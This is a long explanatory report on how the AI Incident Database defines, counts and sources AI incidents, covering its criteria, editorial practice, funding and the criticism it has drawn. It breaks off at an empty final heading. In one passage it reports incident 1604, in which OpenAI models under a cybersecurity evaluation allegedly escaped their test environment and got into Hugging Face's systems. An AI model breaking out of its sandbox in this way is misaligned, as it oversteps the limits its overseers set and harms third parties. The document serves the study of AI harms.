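# How the AI Incident Database defines and counts AI incidents, and what its critics say

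## What the AI Incident Database is and why it was built

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public archive of events in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began the work in 2018 and opened the archive to the public in November 2020 with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups. Another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, has run it since 2022. Researchers and journalists use its entries as examples, and Stanford University's annual AI Index publishes the database's yearly total of incidents.

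### A record and its parts

The AI Incident Database lists numbered incidents, each with one or more reports beneath it. On 21 September 2026, its home page included incident 1695, in which an AI tool that transcribes medical appointments reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record. The report under it was a news article from the Australian broadcaster ABC. In incident 1697, a former police officer in California reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The report under that incident was a district attorney's press release.

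Incident 1604 shows what a full record in the AI Incident Database contains. Its title, *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, presents the event as an allegation. According to the short description, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability allegedly got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The record then lists the incident date (11 July 2026), the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the implicated systems (AI Incident Database, 2026). The developer is whoever built or supplied the system, and the deployer is whoever put it to use. The record lists OpenAI as both, and also as a harmed party alongside Hugging Face. In a voice-cloning fraud, the deployer would be the fraudster. The implicated systems include a model named GPT-5.6 Sol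 and an unidentified model that OpenAI had not yet released. The record also includes general classes, such as "large language model developers", so that users can find every incident involving that class.

The editors added incident 1604 on 22 July, eleven days after it happened. The gap can be far longer, because they number incidents in the order they enter the archive, not the order they happened.

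Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define the terms on which the whole scheme rests:

- A **report** is one source document, such as a news article or a court filing, attached to an incident.
- An **incident** is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Each incident has one number.
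- An **issue** is an alleged harm or near harm by an AI system that has not yet occurred, or that nobody has yet detected.
- A **variant** is a separate incident that involves the same system as a known one, with substantially similar causes and substantially similar harm.

If a security researcher finds that a hospital's chatbot could leak patient files, that counts as an issue. If the chatbot then leaks a patient's file, the leak is an incident, and ten newspaper articles about it are ten reports of one incident. A second leak from the same chatbot, by the same route and with the same kind of harm, is a variant. Incident 1604 had eight reports at one stage and twelve by late November 2026, but remained a single incident.

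### A spreadsheet and a choice of word

McGregor started with what he calls "a humble spreadsheet" and chose the word "incident" for its entries. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a set of slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), McGregor (2026) explains why he rejected the alternatives. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" exclude intentional harm. "Vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" describe a condition rather than an event (he calls them "not event-y"). He found "catastrophe", "misuse", "recall" and "crash" too specific.

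The choice has greatly affected what the archive contains. The editors added 148 incidents from May to July, which Atherton (2026) sorted by theme in the *AI Incident Roundup* for those months. The largest group, with 27 incidents, was scams, impersonation and fraud infrastructure, and another 12 concerned synthetic sexual images and similar abuse. In many of these cases the AI system did what its user wanted. An archive of malfunctions would exclude them, so an AIID total is not a count of AI systems breaking down.

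Much of the first material came from lists that other people had kept informally. In the launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, McGregor thanked Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall, Charlie Pownall, Roman Yampolskiy, Sam Yoon and a group at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Partnership's *AI Incident Database* page dates the announcement to 18 November 2020. McGregor wrote it as a representative of the XPRIZE Foundation, a Partnership member that runs prize competitions. The Partnership's own reason for taking part was that its researchers had looked for a comprehensive overview of AI safety and fairness failures and found none, according to its *Tracking When AI Systems Fail*, from January 2021.

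### The founding purpose

In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, McGregor argues that a shared collection of past AI failures would let companies learn from one another's mistakes. Mature industries such as aviation collect their failures and use them to make their products safer. AI systems already cause harm in the real world, but their makers have no collective memory of it, so companies repeat one another's mistakes in design, development and deployment.

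Aviation was one of two models for the database. In the launch announcement, McGregor credited decades of improvements prompted by incidents with an eightyfold fall in fatalities since 1970. That is generous, since aircraft, navigation and pilot training all changed over the same period, though some of those changes were responses to crash investigators' findings. Air-safety specialists call an event an "accident" if it causes substantial damage or loss of life, and an "incident" if it substantially raises the risk of an accident, as when a crew quickly puts out a small cockpit fire. McGregor widened "incident" to cover both in the AIID.

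The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system (CVE), a public catalogue that in 2020 listed more than 141,000 known security flaws in software. Each flaw has an identifier, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. The AIID numbers its incidents for the same reason, so that people can refer to the same harmful event.

Neither model fits the AIID completely. Air-crash investigators can recover the flight recorder and question the airline, whereas AIID editors work from what others have made public, mostly news. A CVE entry identifies a flaw that a vendor can patch, while an AIID incident describes an outcome whose technical cause may never become public.

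McGregor had particular users in mind, such as a product manager planning a recommendation system for children. The manager could find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and write requirements to guard against a repeat. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and find incident 72, in which a machine translation turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them" and led to his arrest. An engineer working on a self-driving car could learn from incident 36, in which an image-recognition system in China picked up a woman's picture on the side of a bus and she was publicly shamed for jaywalking.

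These people need the archive to hold good cases, but not every case. The engineer has to be able to trust the account of the bus and turn it into a test for the car. That test is the same whether the archive holds half of all such mix-ups or one in two hundred. The engineer loses out only if a whole kind of failure is missing, since ten more examples of a familiar kind add little.

The fourth user in the announcement, the researcher, had a different need. McGregor observed that researchers could not track AI incidents "at the population level", and gave the example of showing how the rate of incidents involving policing changes over time. A search for "policing" then returned 14 incidents. Measuring a trend requires a record that is complete, or at least equally incomplete every year, and the case for a collective memory gives no reason to expect either. The ambition for the database has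 since grown. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) called it "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". Much of the criticism of the AIID concerns whether a collection of cases can serve as a measure.

It is hard to tell how far the archive has served its original purpose. The achievements that McGregor listed in 2026 include helping to lay the foundations for the common framework for reporting AI incidents built by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. They also include analysis that *The Guardian* relied on for a story about deepfake fraud. The list does not include a documented case of a company that read a record and avoided a repeat. Such cases would be hard to document, since a failure that never happens produces no news story and companies seldom publish their near misses.

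### From the Partnership to the Collaborative

On 29 March 2022, the AI Incident Database announced in a recruitment notice, *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022), that the project had formed a separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, after a fivefold increase in funding. *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* (Schwartz, 2022) described the Collaborative as the "new non-profit" behind the database and reported that it reached full staffing on 12 July.

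McGregor and his colleagues chose the word "Collaborative" because they expected companies and governments to collect incidents too and to share the data. In June 2026 McGregor wrote that this had not happened as they had hoped, and he mostly blamed liability. If a company writes an honest, detailed account of how its product hurt someone, a plaintiff's lawyer can demand that account in court, so those who know most about a failure have the strongest reason not to write it down. He thinks governments face a political version of the same problem. They have long collected reports of security flaws routinely, but collecting reports of harm can increase what powerful companies owe in damages.

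His diagnosis is plausible, and it bears on the database's founding purpose. Aviation's records are useful because people inside the industry contribute to them. Without developers' own accounts, a product team can often learn from the AIID that something went wrong and who was hurt, but much less often why the system behaved as it did.

### How large it is

The archive's size can be measured in reports or in incidents, and it is easy to mistake the number of reports for the number of incidents. At the launch, the Partnership on AI counted more than 1,000 reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) gave both figures, and McGregor's NIST slides of May 2026 gave an exact number of reports. For incidents, the best recent guide is the highest incident number that the editors have issued. The figures below come from the *AI Incident Roundup*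 for August to October (Atherton, 2025), February to April (Atherton, 2026) and May to July, and the latest one comes from the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page.

| Date | Reports | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | over 1,000 | – |
| September 2024 | over 3,000 | over 750 |
| End of October 2025 | – | highest number 1253 |
| End of April 2026 | – | highest number 1470 |
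| 14 May 2026 | 6,173 | – |
| End of July 2026 | – | highest number 1618 |
| 27 November 2026 | – | highest number 1836 |

The highest incident number is slightly more than the actual count of incidents because, when the editors discover that two numbers cover the same event, they merge the records and retire one number.

The archive held roughly four reports per incident in both 2024 and the spring of 2026, but the number varies widely between incidents. Incident 1375, about OpenAI's decision not to alert Canadian police to a user's violent chats before a school shooting, had 45 reports in late November 2026. Incident 678, a privacy complaint over factual errors by ChatGPT, had one. The number of reports depends on how much people published about an event and how much of it the editors attached, so it is at best a loose guide to how bad the event was.

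### Who edits it and who pays

Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. The AI Incident Database's *About* page names only two incident editors: McGregor, who is also the executive director, and Daniel Atherton, the lead editor. Atherton has a doctorate in English and teaches at Georgetown University. The page credits him with 902 new incidents and 3,336 reports. Those 902 are about half of the archive's incidents, even when measured against the highest incident number of late November 2026. The next largest total is 156 incidents, from all anonymous contributors combined. The Collaborative's board has three voting members: Patrick Hall of George Washington University, Heather Frase of the firm Veraitech and Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University.

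People outside the Collaborative now do much of the engineering. The Collaborative announced in *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (AI Incident Database, February 2024) that it was partnering with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. Schwartz listed four engineers as the Collaborative's staff in 2022, and the *About* page now lists them under the institute.

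The rest of the money has come mainly from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, recommended $100,000 for maintaining the database. Cause IQ, a site that compiles data on American non-profits, lists a $550,000 grant from the Waking Up Foundation. The Mozilla Foundation gave the Collaborative an award from its technology fund.

By the start of 2026 this was no longer enough. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, an appeal dated 25 January, reported that hosting costs had jumped in December as traffic outgrew the servers' free capacity. In November, users had transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times, and McGregor suspected that some of them were AI agents. He did not think philanthropic money was well suited to routine maintenance, so he turned to the governance, risk and compliance industry, whose firms sell software and advice for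 following rules and managing risks. The Collaborative would run a one-year trial with a limited number of sponsors, led by the company Trustible. Sponsors would get early and guaranteed access to incident data, joint branding opportunities and "direct input into the development of the database".

These firms have a commercial interest in incident data, which McGregor openly acknowledged. He pointed out that companies were already buying advertisements against Google searches for the database's address, and he invited them to sponsor it directly, because "people need solutions after they understand the problem demonstrated by incidents". A long list of AI harms helps to sell products that promise to prevent them, so sponsors have a reason to want the archive to grow, but this is not evidence that any of them has influenced a record. The sponsor benefit closest to editorial involvement is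 "direct input", and McGregor did not specify in the appeal whether this covers anything beyond features and data fields.

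## What counts as an AI incident

Version 2 of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, gives an editor five questions to answer before creating a new incident:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

Atherton and McGregor call their rules defaults, and editors may depart from them if applying them strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. Normally, an event must meet five criteria to count as an AI incident.

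### The five-question test

A specific event is something that happened to someone, in some setting, at some time, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. A paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack doesn't describe such an event, so the database records it as an issue instead of an incident. A series of occurrences can also count as a specific event if an editor can trace it, as with a disinformation campaign that one group ran for one purpose.

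The AI system does not have to be identified. An editor may not know which chatbot a lawyer used, for example, but the source has to establish that the lawyer used one. Atherton and McGregor define AI broadly, as machine capabilities that people commonly associate with human intelligence, such as prediction, perception and language use. The "system" can also include the sensors, databases, rules and human operators around the AI. But an event does not qualify just because it involves an AI company or project. If a company's AI programme exposes employees' data through faulty access controls, the leak is outside the database's scope because no AI helped to cause it.

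Under the guide, the editor answers the third question with the but-for test from law. The editor imagines the same situation without the AI system's action, output or omission, and asks, "would this specific harm probably have occurred in substantially the same way?" If the answer is no, the AI system is "implicated".

An AI system can be implicated in an incident without being the sole cause or at fault. The AI Incident Database's *Flock Safety* page, which covers a maker of licence-plate readers, includes an example. In incident 1717, a reader in Toledo, Ohio, wrongly matched a man's truck to a stolen plate. Police stopped him at gunpoint and released a dog, which bit him. One officer later received a reprimand for failing to verify the plate. The reader is implicated because the stop would not have happened without the misreading, but a careful officer would also have prevented the harm.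 A system can also be implicated without malfunctioning, as in many of the scams in the archive.

The phrase "in substantially the same way" makes the test easier to pass than it first appears. Fraudsters posed as people's relatives over the phone long before voice cloning, and some victims of a cloned voice would have believed an ordinary impostor. The AI is still implicated in those cases because the fraud would have worked differently without it. Read literally, the test requires that AI changed how the harm happened, but it admits many cases in which AI made little difference to whether the harm happened.

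The fourth question has a low threshold. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial, reputational, political or environmental, and a wrongly suspended account may be enough. Near harm requires a chain of events that could readily have caused harm but was stopped by something outside the AI system. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard contained the problem. It is also near harm if a bank employee stops a victim of a voice-cloning scam from transferring money, provided a source documents both the scam and the intervention.

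It is harder to decide whether a person is inside or outside an AI system when their job is to supervise it. An AI system can include its human operators, so a safety driver who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car could be either part of the system or an outside rescuer. For road vehicles, Atherton and McGregor largely avoid this problem by ordinarily treating an unsafe manoeuvre as an incident in itself.

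To count as an incident, a mistake by an AI system must also have consequences. If a chatbot invents a legal citation and a lawyer files it in court, that is an incident even if the lawyer later corrects the filing, because the court and the other parties have to deal with it. If a colleague catches the citation in a private draft, it is normally a product error or an issue. A chatbot outage is not ordinarily an incident either, even if thousands of users complain, because many small annoyances do not add up to a harm under these rules. An outage becomes an incident if, for example, it interrupts emergency care or causes material financial loss.

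At least one source must support the essential event, and the editor must be able to express any uncertainty without turning the record into speculation. The source can be a news article, and the event doesn't have to have been proved in court.

### Two hard records

Incident 3 easily passes four of the five questions. *Crashes with Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS)*, its record in the AI Incident Database, describes how a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea in October 2018, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor data led an automated system to push the nose down repeatedly. The record includes an unreviewed variant, the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, which killed 157. Ethiopian investigators concluded that the most probable cause of the second crash was that a wrong sensor reading triggered a series of nose-down commands from MCAS, which the crew could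 not overcome. Nobody disputes the events or the deaths, and the aircraft would probably not have crashed in this way without MCAS.

It is hard to say whether MCAS was AI. It activated when the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed a threshold. An analyst who classified the record noted that it was unclear whether MCAS relied on machine learning or on "sophisticated rules". Under the guide, rules and sensors can be parts of an AI system, but a capability such as perception or prediction has to play a meaningful role, and comparing a sensor reading with a threshold hardly seems to qualify. If it did, much industrial control equipment would too, and many ordinary factory accidents would belong in the database. A strict editor might well reject incident 3 today. Engineers would then lose a useful example of what happens when an automated system relies on a faulty sensor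 and keeps overriding the people in charge.

Incident 1697, the case of the Californian police officer, raises the opposite problem, because there is a plausible AI system but it is unclear how much it contributed. The facts come from a *Los Angeles Times* story by Lin, published as *Ex-Calif. officer pleads guilty to tracking woman using LE database*. The officer admitted contacting the woman over nine months, sometimes more than 100 times a day. In 2023 he made 13 improper queries in a state police database, some of them about her and his wife. In June 2024, after she had left him, he allegedly used his department's plate reader to find her new boyfriend. He also drove past her house. He pleaded guilty to three misdemeanours, including unauthorised computer access.

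Plate readers fit the guide's definition of AI reasonably well, since they recognise characters in images, but most of the harm fails the but-for test. The officer did not need a plate reader to phone the woman or drive to her home, and the 13 queries went to an ordinary database. The search for the boyfriend does pass, because without the reader the officer would have had no automatic record of where the boyfriend's car had been and would have had to find him some other way. According to the incident's title, the officer also used the reader to track the woman, but the only plate-reader search in Lin's account was for the boyfriend.

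The case of an officer who misuses a valid login to get plate-reader data falls between two examples in the guide. Atherton and McGregor count malicious use, including surveillance, as an incident. They exclude the leak of employees' records from an AI programme with faulty access controls, and the officer's misuse is also a failure of access control. The best reason for treating the two cases differently is that the plate reader produced the location data the officer misused, whereas AI did not produce the employees' records.

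This judgement affects more than one record. The *Flock Safety* page names at least 17 incidents, ten of which involve alleged police misuse of the system or its data. The other seven mostly involve drivers whom police stopped or arrested by mistake. An editor who read the but-for test strictly could drop many of the ten, while one who read it literally would keep them all.

### How the rules developed

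The AI Incident Database deliberately started with open-ended criteria. *Defining an "AI Incident"*, published by the database, says that computer scientists and philosophers had long disagreed about what AI is, so the database would adopt "adaptive criteria" and decide on submissions under a growing set of rules. As in case law, each hard case can add a rule for the next one.

By November 2022, the database held more than 300 incidents and had a backlog of submissions that described a danger but no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed "issues" as a second category for these submissions. Its main example was at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints. The editors had held these back until someone reported a case of the system misidentifying a person.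 They could instead have counted the system's existence as a violation of privacy and of the right not to suffer discrimination. But the paper pointed out that the people running the checkpoints might impose the same harms without the system, so the reports could fail the requirement that the incident would not have occurred without AI. The editors could add the reports to the archive as issues without deciding whether they described an incident.

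In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues gave three simpler examples of submissions that were not incidents: a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that had not yet harmed anyone, a general warning about deepfakes in online relationships, and research showing that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software.

The checkpoint case also shows that the causal requirement is older than the 2026 guide. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues applied it more strictly than the editors appear to have done for incident 1697. They asked whether people would have suffered the same harm without the AI, not whether they would have suffered it in the same way. Near harm is also older than the guide. In 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gave the example of incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights.

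The five questions therefore mostly describe existing practice. Atherton and McGregor's list of what is new or clarified in Version 2 includes neither the five questions nor the but-for test. The additions that affect what counts concern what a single record can cover. A campaign and one episode within it can now both be incidents, if each is useful separately. Editors can also list an interest such as privacy or "epistemic integrity" (people's ability to know what is true) as the thing harmed. Most of the other additions concern wording, labels and upkeep. The guide gives no dates for the rules on outages and unfiled legal drafts, so these could be old or new.

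The list omits an apparent change in how the database treats harms to society as a whole. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database indexed such harms even when no individual had clearly suffered. They cited incident 348, in which YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Under the 2026 guide, a source that presents only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, supports an issue, not an incident. Incident 348 appears to be such a case. Version 2 is the default for new work, and Atherton and McGregor want any broad clean-up of older records to be a separate project. Unless that happens, the archive will contain incidents that editors admitted under different standards.

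### Allegations and two kinds of error

The guide's main principle is that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently judge every factual claim. McGregor and colleagues had already written in 2022 that in most cases the decision depends on whether someone is alleging that an event meets the criteria. The editors rely on public material, so they could hardly work any other way.

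Harm therefore never enters the database if nobody noticed the AI. Suppose a bank's software wrongly scores a loan applicant as a bad risk and the bank sends a standard letter of refusal. The applicant has no reason to suspect an algorithm, so there is no allegation and no news story. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn that the archive may underrepresent harms that occur inside private organisations or during ordinary administration.

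The opposite error is to include a harm in the database because somebody wrongly blamed AI for it. A politician may dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake, or a detection tool may label a real photograph as synthetic. Atherton and McGregor caution that a detection tool's output alone may not justify stating as fact that AI generated something.

Editors use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for disputed claims, even after a settlement in which nobody admitted wrongdoing. If a company admits an event, or a court or regulator formally finds a violation, editors can state it directly. They should not guess which company made an unidentified chatbot based on how popular a company's product is. If later reporting undermines a central claim, the editor should pause work on the record or revise it. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, the editor may need to reclassify the record as something other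 than an incident, or remove it.

This addresses only one of the two errors, and only partly. Someone has to publish the correction and an editor has to see it, and corrections often get less attention than the original story. Careful wording helps people who read the record, but an "alleged" incident counts the same as a proven one in a yearly total. There is no record to correct when nobody noticed that AI was involved in a harm.

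### Criticism from inside and outside

Some of the people who run the database have criticized its definition. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents to find those that strained the editorial rules. They concluded that the but-for question sometimes can't be answered, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the AI system. Companies can lose or destroy the relevant logs, and customers can alter a system after buying it, so even a law requiring companies to report would leave gaps.

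The extent of harm can also be hard to determine. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. The scandal could count as one incident or as one for every family. Severity is hard to judge when a harm leaves no visible injury or loss. Analysts who classified such harms often could not tell whether a harm had occurred or only might have. Clearer instructions reduced their disagreements but did not end them.

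Paeth and colleagues chose their examples because they were difficult, and did not estimate how many of the 750 incidents were ambiguous. Their study is good evidence that these problems exist, but it does not give an error rate for the database.

Researchers who use the AIID have to resolve these ambiguities. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues classified 499 incidents from the AIID and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). When they could not tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision had been wrong and had caused significant harm. A study that does this can count a cautiously worded allegation as a definite harm.

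In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) argued that three incidents listed in AIAAIC, another incident collection, might not qualify, depending on the definition. Adobe trained an image generator on competitors' images, OpenAI collected YouTube material to train a model, and scientific journals published papers with AI-generated introductions. Because these entries came from AIAAIC, they are not evidence of mistakes in the AIID. The 2026 guide would probably exclude the first two, since collecting data to train AI does not by itself make an event an incident. Agarwal and Nene's broader criticism does apply to the AIID. They found that neither collection held enough information to judge how severe an incident was, and that manual review leaves room for individual editors' biases.

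### One crash under three definitions

The Lion Air crash shows how the definitions differ. Under the AIID's definition, the crash is an incident if MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the plane, counts as an AI system. That is doubtful, but the editors have kept the crash in the database.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. The deaths in the Boeing 737 Max crashes clearly meet the harm requirement. The definition also requires an AI system, meaning one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and it is debatable whether MCAS, which responds to a threshold, infers anything. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to classify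 news stories, nevertheless classified MCAS as AI. OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) explains that MCAS "makes automated decisions based on sensor data". That description also fits a household thermostat, so the monitor's reasoning is looser than the OECD's own definition.

AIAAIC does not have to decide whether MCAS was AI, because it covers "AI, algorithms, and automation", and MCAS was certainly automation. The crash also meets its definition of an incident, which is a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

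The same aircraft had flown the day before with a failed sensor and had landed safely. If the crew prevented a crash by counteracting MCAS, the AIID would probably count that flight as an incident, because its definition includes near harm. The OECD would call it a hazard, its term for an event that could plausibly have led to harm. AIAAIC's classification would depend on whether the flight became public and whether it amounted to an emergency.

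The definitions differ in how well they cover slow harm. Li and colleagues point out that the AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over years, such as a gradual loss of human creativity, are unlikely to appear in either. The OECD's definition also covers a "circumstance or series of events", which makes it easier to include such harms. But the OECD's monitor relies on news stories, so it may miss slow harms that are never reported.

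## How news reports become incident records

An event can pass every test in the editors' guide and still never enter the AI Incident Database, because somebody first has to notice it, publish it and send it in. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, a paper that McGregor co-wrote, describe this route as a funnel with six filters:

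1. **Detection:** the harm happens, and people are able to detect it.
2. **Attribution:** someone recognises that AI was behind it.
3. **Recording:** someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches someone who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

### From a Facebook page to incident 1456

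Incident 1456 concerns a Facebook video in which the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić appeared to endorse Immediate Matrix. The page posed as the news channel N1, and the audio was reportedly AI-generated. The record gives the date as 3 December 2023.

The video was public and therefore easy to find, but attributing it to AI was harder. A viewer who believed the video saw only a footballer selling something, and a sceptical one might have blamed an impressionist. Someone had to conclude that the voice was synthetic, and someone had to save or describe the video before it disappeared and publish an account that others could find.

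The record entered the database between February and April 2026, more than two years after the video appeared. During those months, Atherton was searching Balkan news outlets and fact-checking services for incidents that the database had missed. The database's scope probably didn't cause the delay, because under the guide a scam can count as an incident as soon as someone uses the fake material on a target, even if nobody pays.

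Mengesha and colleagues also describe a harm that would probably never reach the database. In their example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country lowers the scores of people from certain postcodes, but no applicant can afford to pursue a claim and no journalist reports it.

The disadvantages multiply from one filter to the next. In an invented example, an event with a 90% chance of passing each filter it reaches has a 53% chance of ending up in the database. If the chance at each filter is 50%, the overall chance is less than 2%.

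The events most likely to be recorded are sudden, novel and obviously about AI, and they affect English speakers who can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues give as examples a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral and a fatal self-driving crash that a regulator investigates. Cases of algorithmic bias that surface through a lawsuit have a moderate chance of being recorded. Slow, diffuse harms to poor or remote communities are the least likely to be. These rankings are informed judgements, since nobody has measured how many events each filter stops.

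Atherton and McGregor expect prominent companies to be overrepresented too. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found a big technology company among the developers or deployers in 35% of them. Their prominence probably explains part of that share, but these companies also have billions of users, which gives them more opportunities to cause harm.

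### Why most of the sources are news

Atherton and McGregor prefer to base a record on a primary document, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. They rank independent reporting second, then specialised or local sources with unique facts, and finally first-hand social media posts. In practice, most submissions are news articles because the preferred documents are seldom publicly available.

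McGregor thinks the risk of lawsuits deters companies from writing down harms, and this risk has grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. McGregor notes that many companies do collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He advises companies to have their lawyers turn internal incidents into engineering requirements in a way that adds no liability. That could make products safer, but it would not add any records to the public archive.

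The database has tried asking companies for their side, and since 2023 its editors have tagged official responses from developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 reports with that tag and found that only five were official, proactive responses. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, legislators and other parties, or statements companies had given to journalists or regulators. None of the 163 appeared to have come directly from a company. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, also found that AI developers and users report too little.

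Legal reporting requirements don't fill the gap. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but these reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. California's law and a New York law due to take effect in 2027 cover only a handful of frontier developers and a few kinds of event, such as catastrophic harm and security breaches. Neither law requires the reports to be published. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents.

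The United States has no national AI incident database, but Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists several research and policy groups that want one. McGregor expects a political fight over any such plan. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission struggled to win its power to publish data on dangerous products, and that power remains contested. He suggests governments start with security incidents, where they would meet less resistance.

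### What companies tell investors

The regular reports that companies listed on US stock markets must publish could be a source of information about AI incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) tested whether AI incidents appear in them. The paper matched 307 incidents from the AIID to 21 listed companies. For each incident, it examined the annual, quarterly and special reports that the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission over the next 12 months.

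Companies identified only four of the 307 incidents. For three more, they disclosed a legal consequence without identifying the incident. Filings after 278 of the incidents contained general language about AI risks, but this language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of those cases. Extending the search to 24 months did not change the overall result.

The few disclosures mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving subsidiary Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that the lack of disclosure for the other incidents is not evidence that companies breached securities law. The legal test is what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a harm that ruins one person's life may be financially trivial to Alphabet, which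 accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applied an easier test to a different set of incidents. It checked only whether a company's filings had ever mentioned the same type of risk. For 42% of incidents, the companies had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the event.

Both studies began with incidents that were already public, so neither can show how many events only companies know about. There are signs that the number is large, at least for security. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The AIID had issued fewer than 2,000 incident numbers in its history. But many security incidents would fail the AIID's test for harm or near harm, so the comparison can't show what fraction of harmful events the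 database misses.

### What submitters and editors add

Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions by the spring of 2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors who corresponded with the database send in articles about incidents that they come across in their reading. Some set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to cover other languages.

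The submission form asks for the article's web address, title, author, dates and full text. An editor removes advertisements and menus but keeps the wording to preserve the evidence. The editor then searches existing records for the same event under other names and spellings. If no record exists, the editor writes a new title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date and adds the tags. Atherton and McGregor allow AI tools to help with research, but editors must open and check every source themselves.

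The editor also decides where the event begins and ends, and should not rely on the article's headline alone. Two careful editors could therefore turn the same articles into different records.

A few people submit most of the reports. The figures above give an average of 40 submissions per named contributor, but Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent only one report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most prolific submitters were current or former editors, and their interests can shape the archive. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound. Richards and colleagues caution that this focus may partly reflect the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

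They see similar biases in the news itself. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, cover some groups of victims more than others, and tend to miss harms that nobody has yet put into words. Richards and colleagues also say that only a very small fraction of reported incidents reach the database, though they don't estimate it, and that almost all of these come from English-language outlets. Atherton's Balkan searches have since added more material in other languages.

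The number of reports attached to an incident is an unreliable measure of media attention, though the database's founders once hoped it would be a good one. In March 2025 the number ranged from 1 to 58, but a single prolific submitter had often supplied many of an incident's reports. One such submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time.

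Under the guide, editors should add a report if it brings new facts, a primary document, a formal response or a substantially different perspective, and avoid rewrites that add no reporting. If a hundred newspapers reprint the same agency story, the editors may attach it only once, so a local scandal with five original investigations could have more reports than an event on front pages worldwide.

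### How many records one event makes

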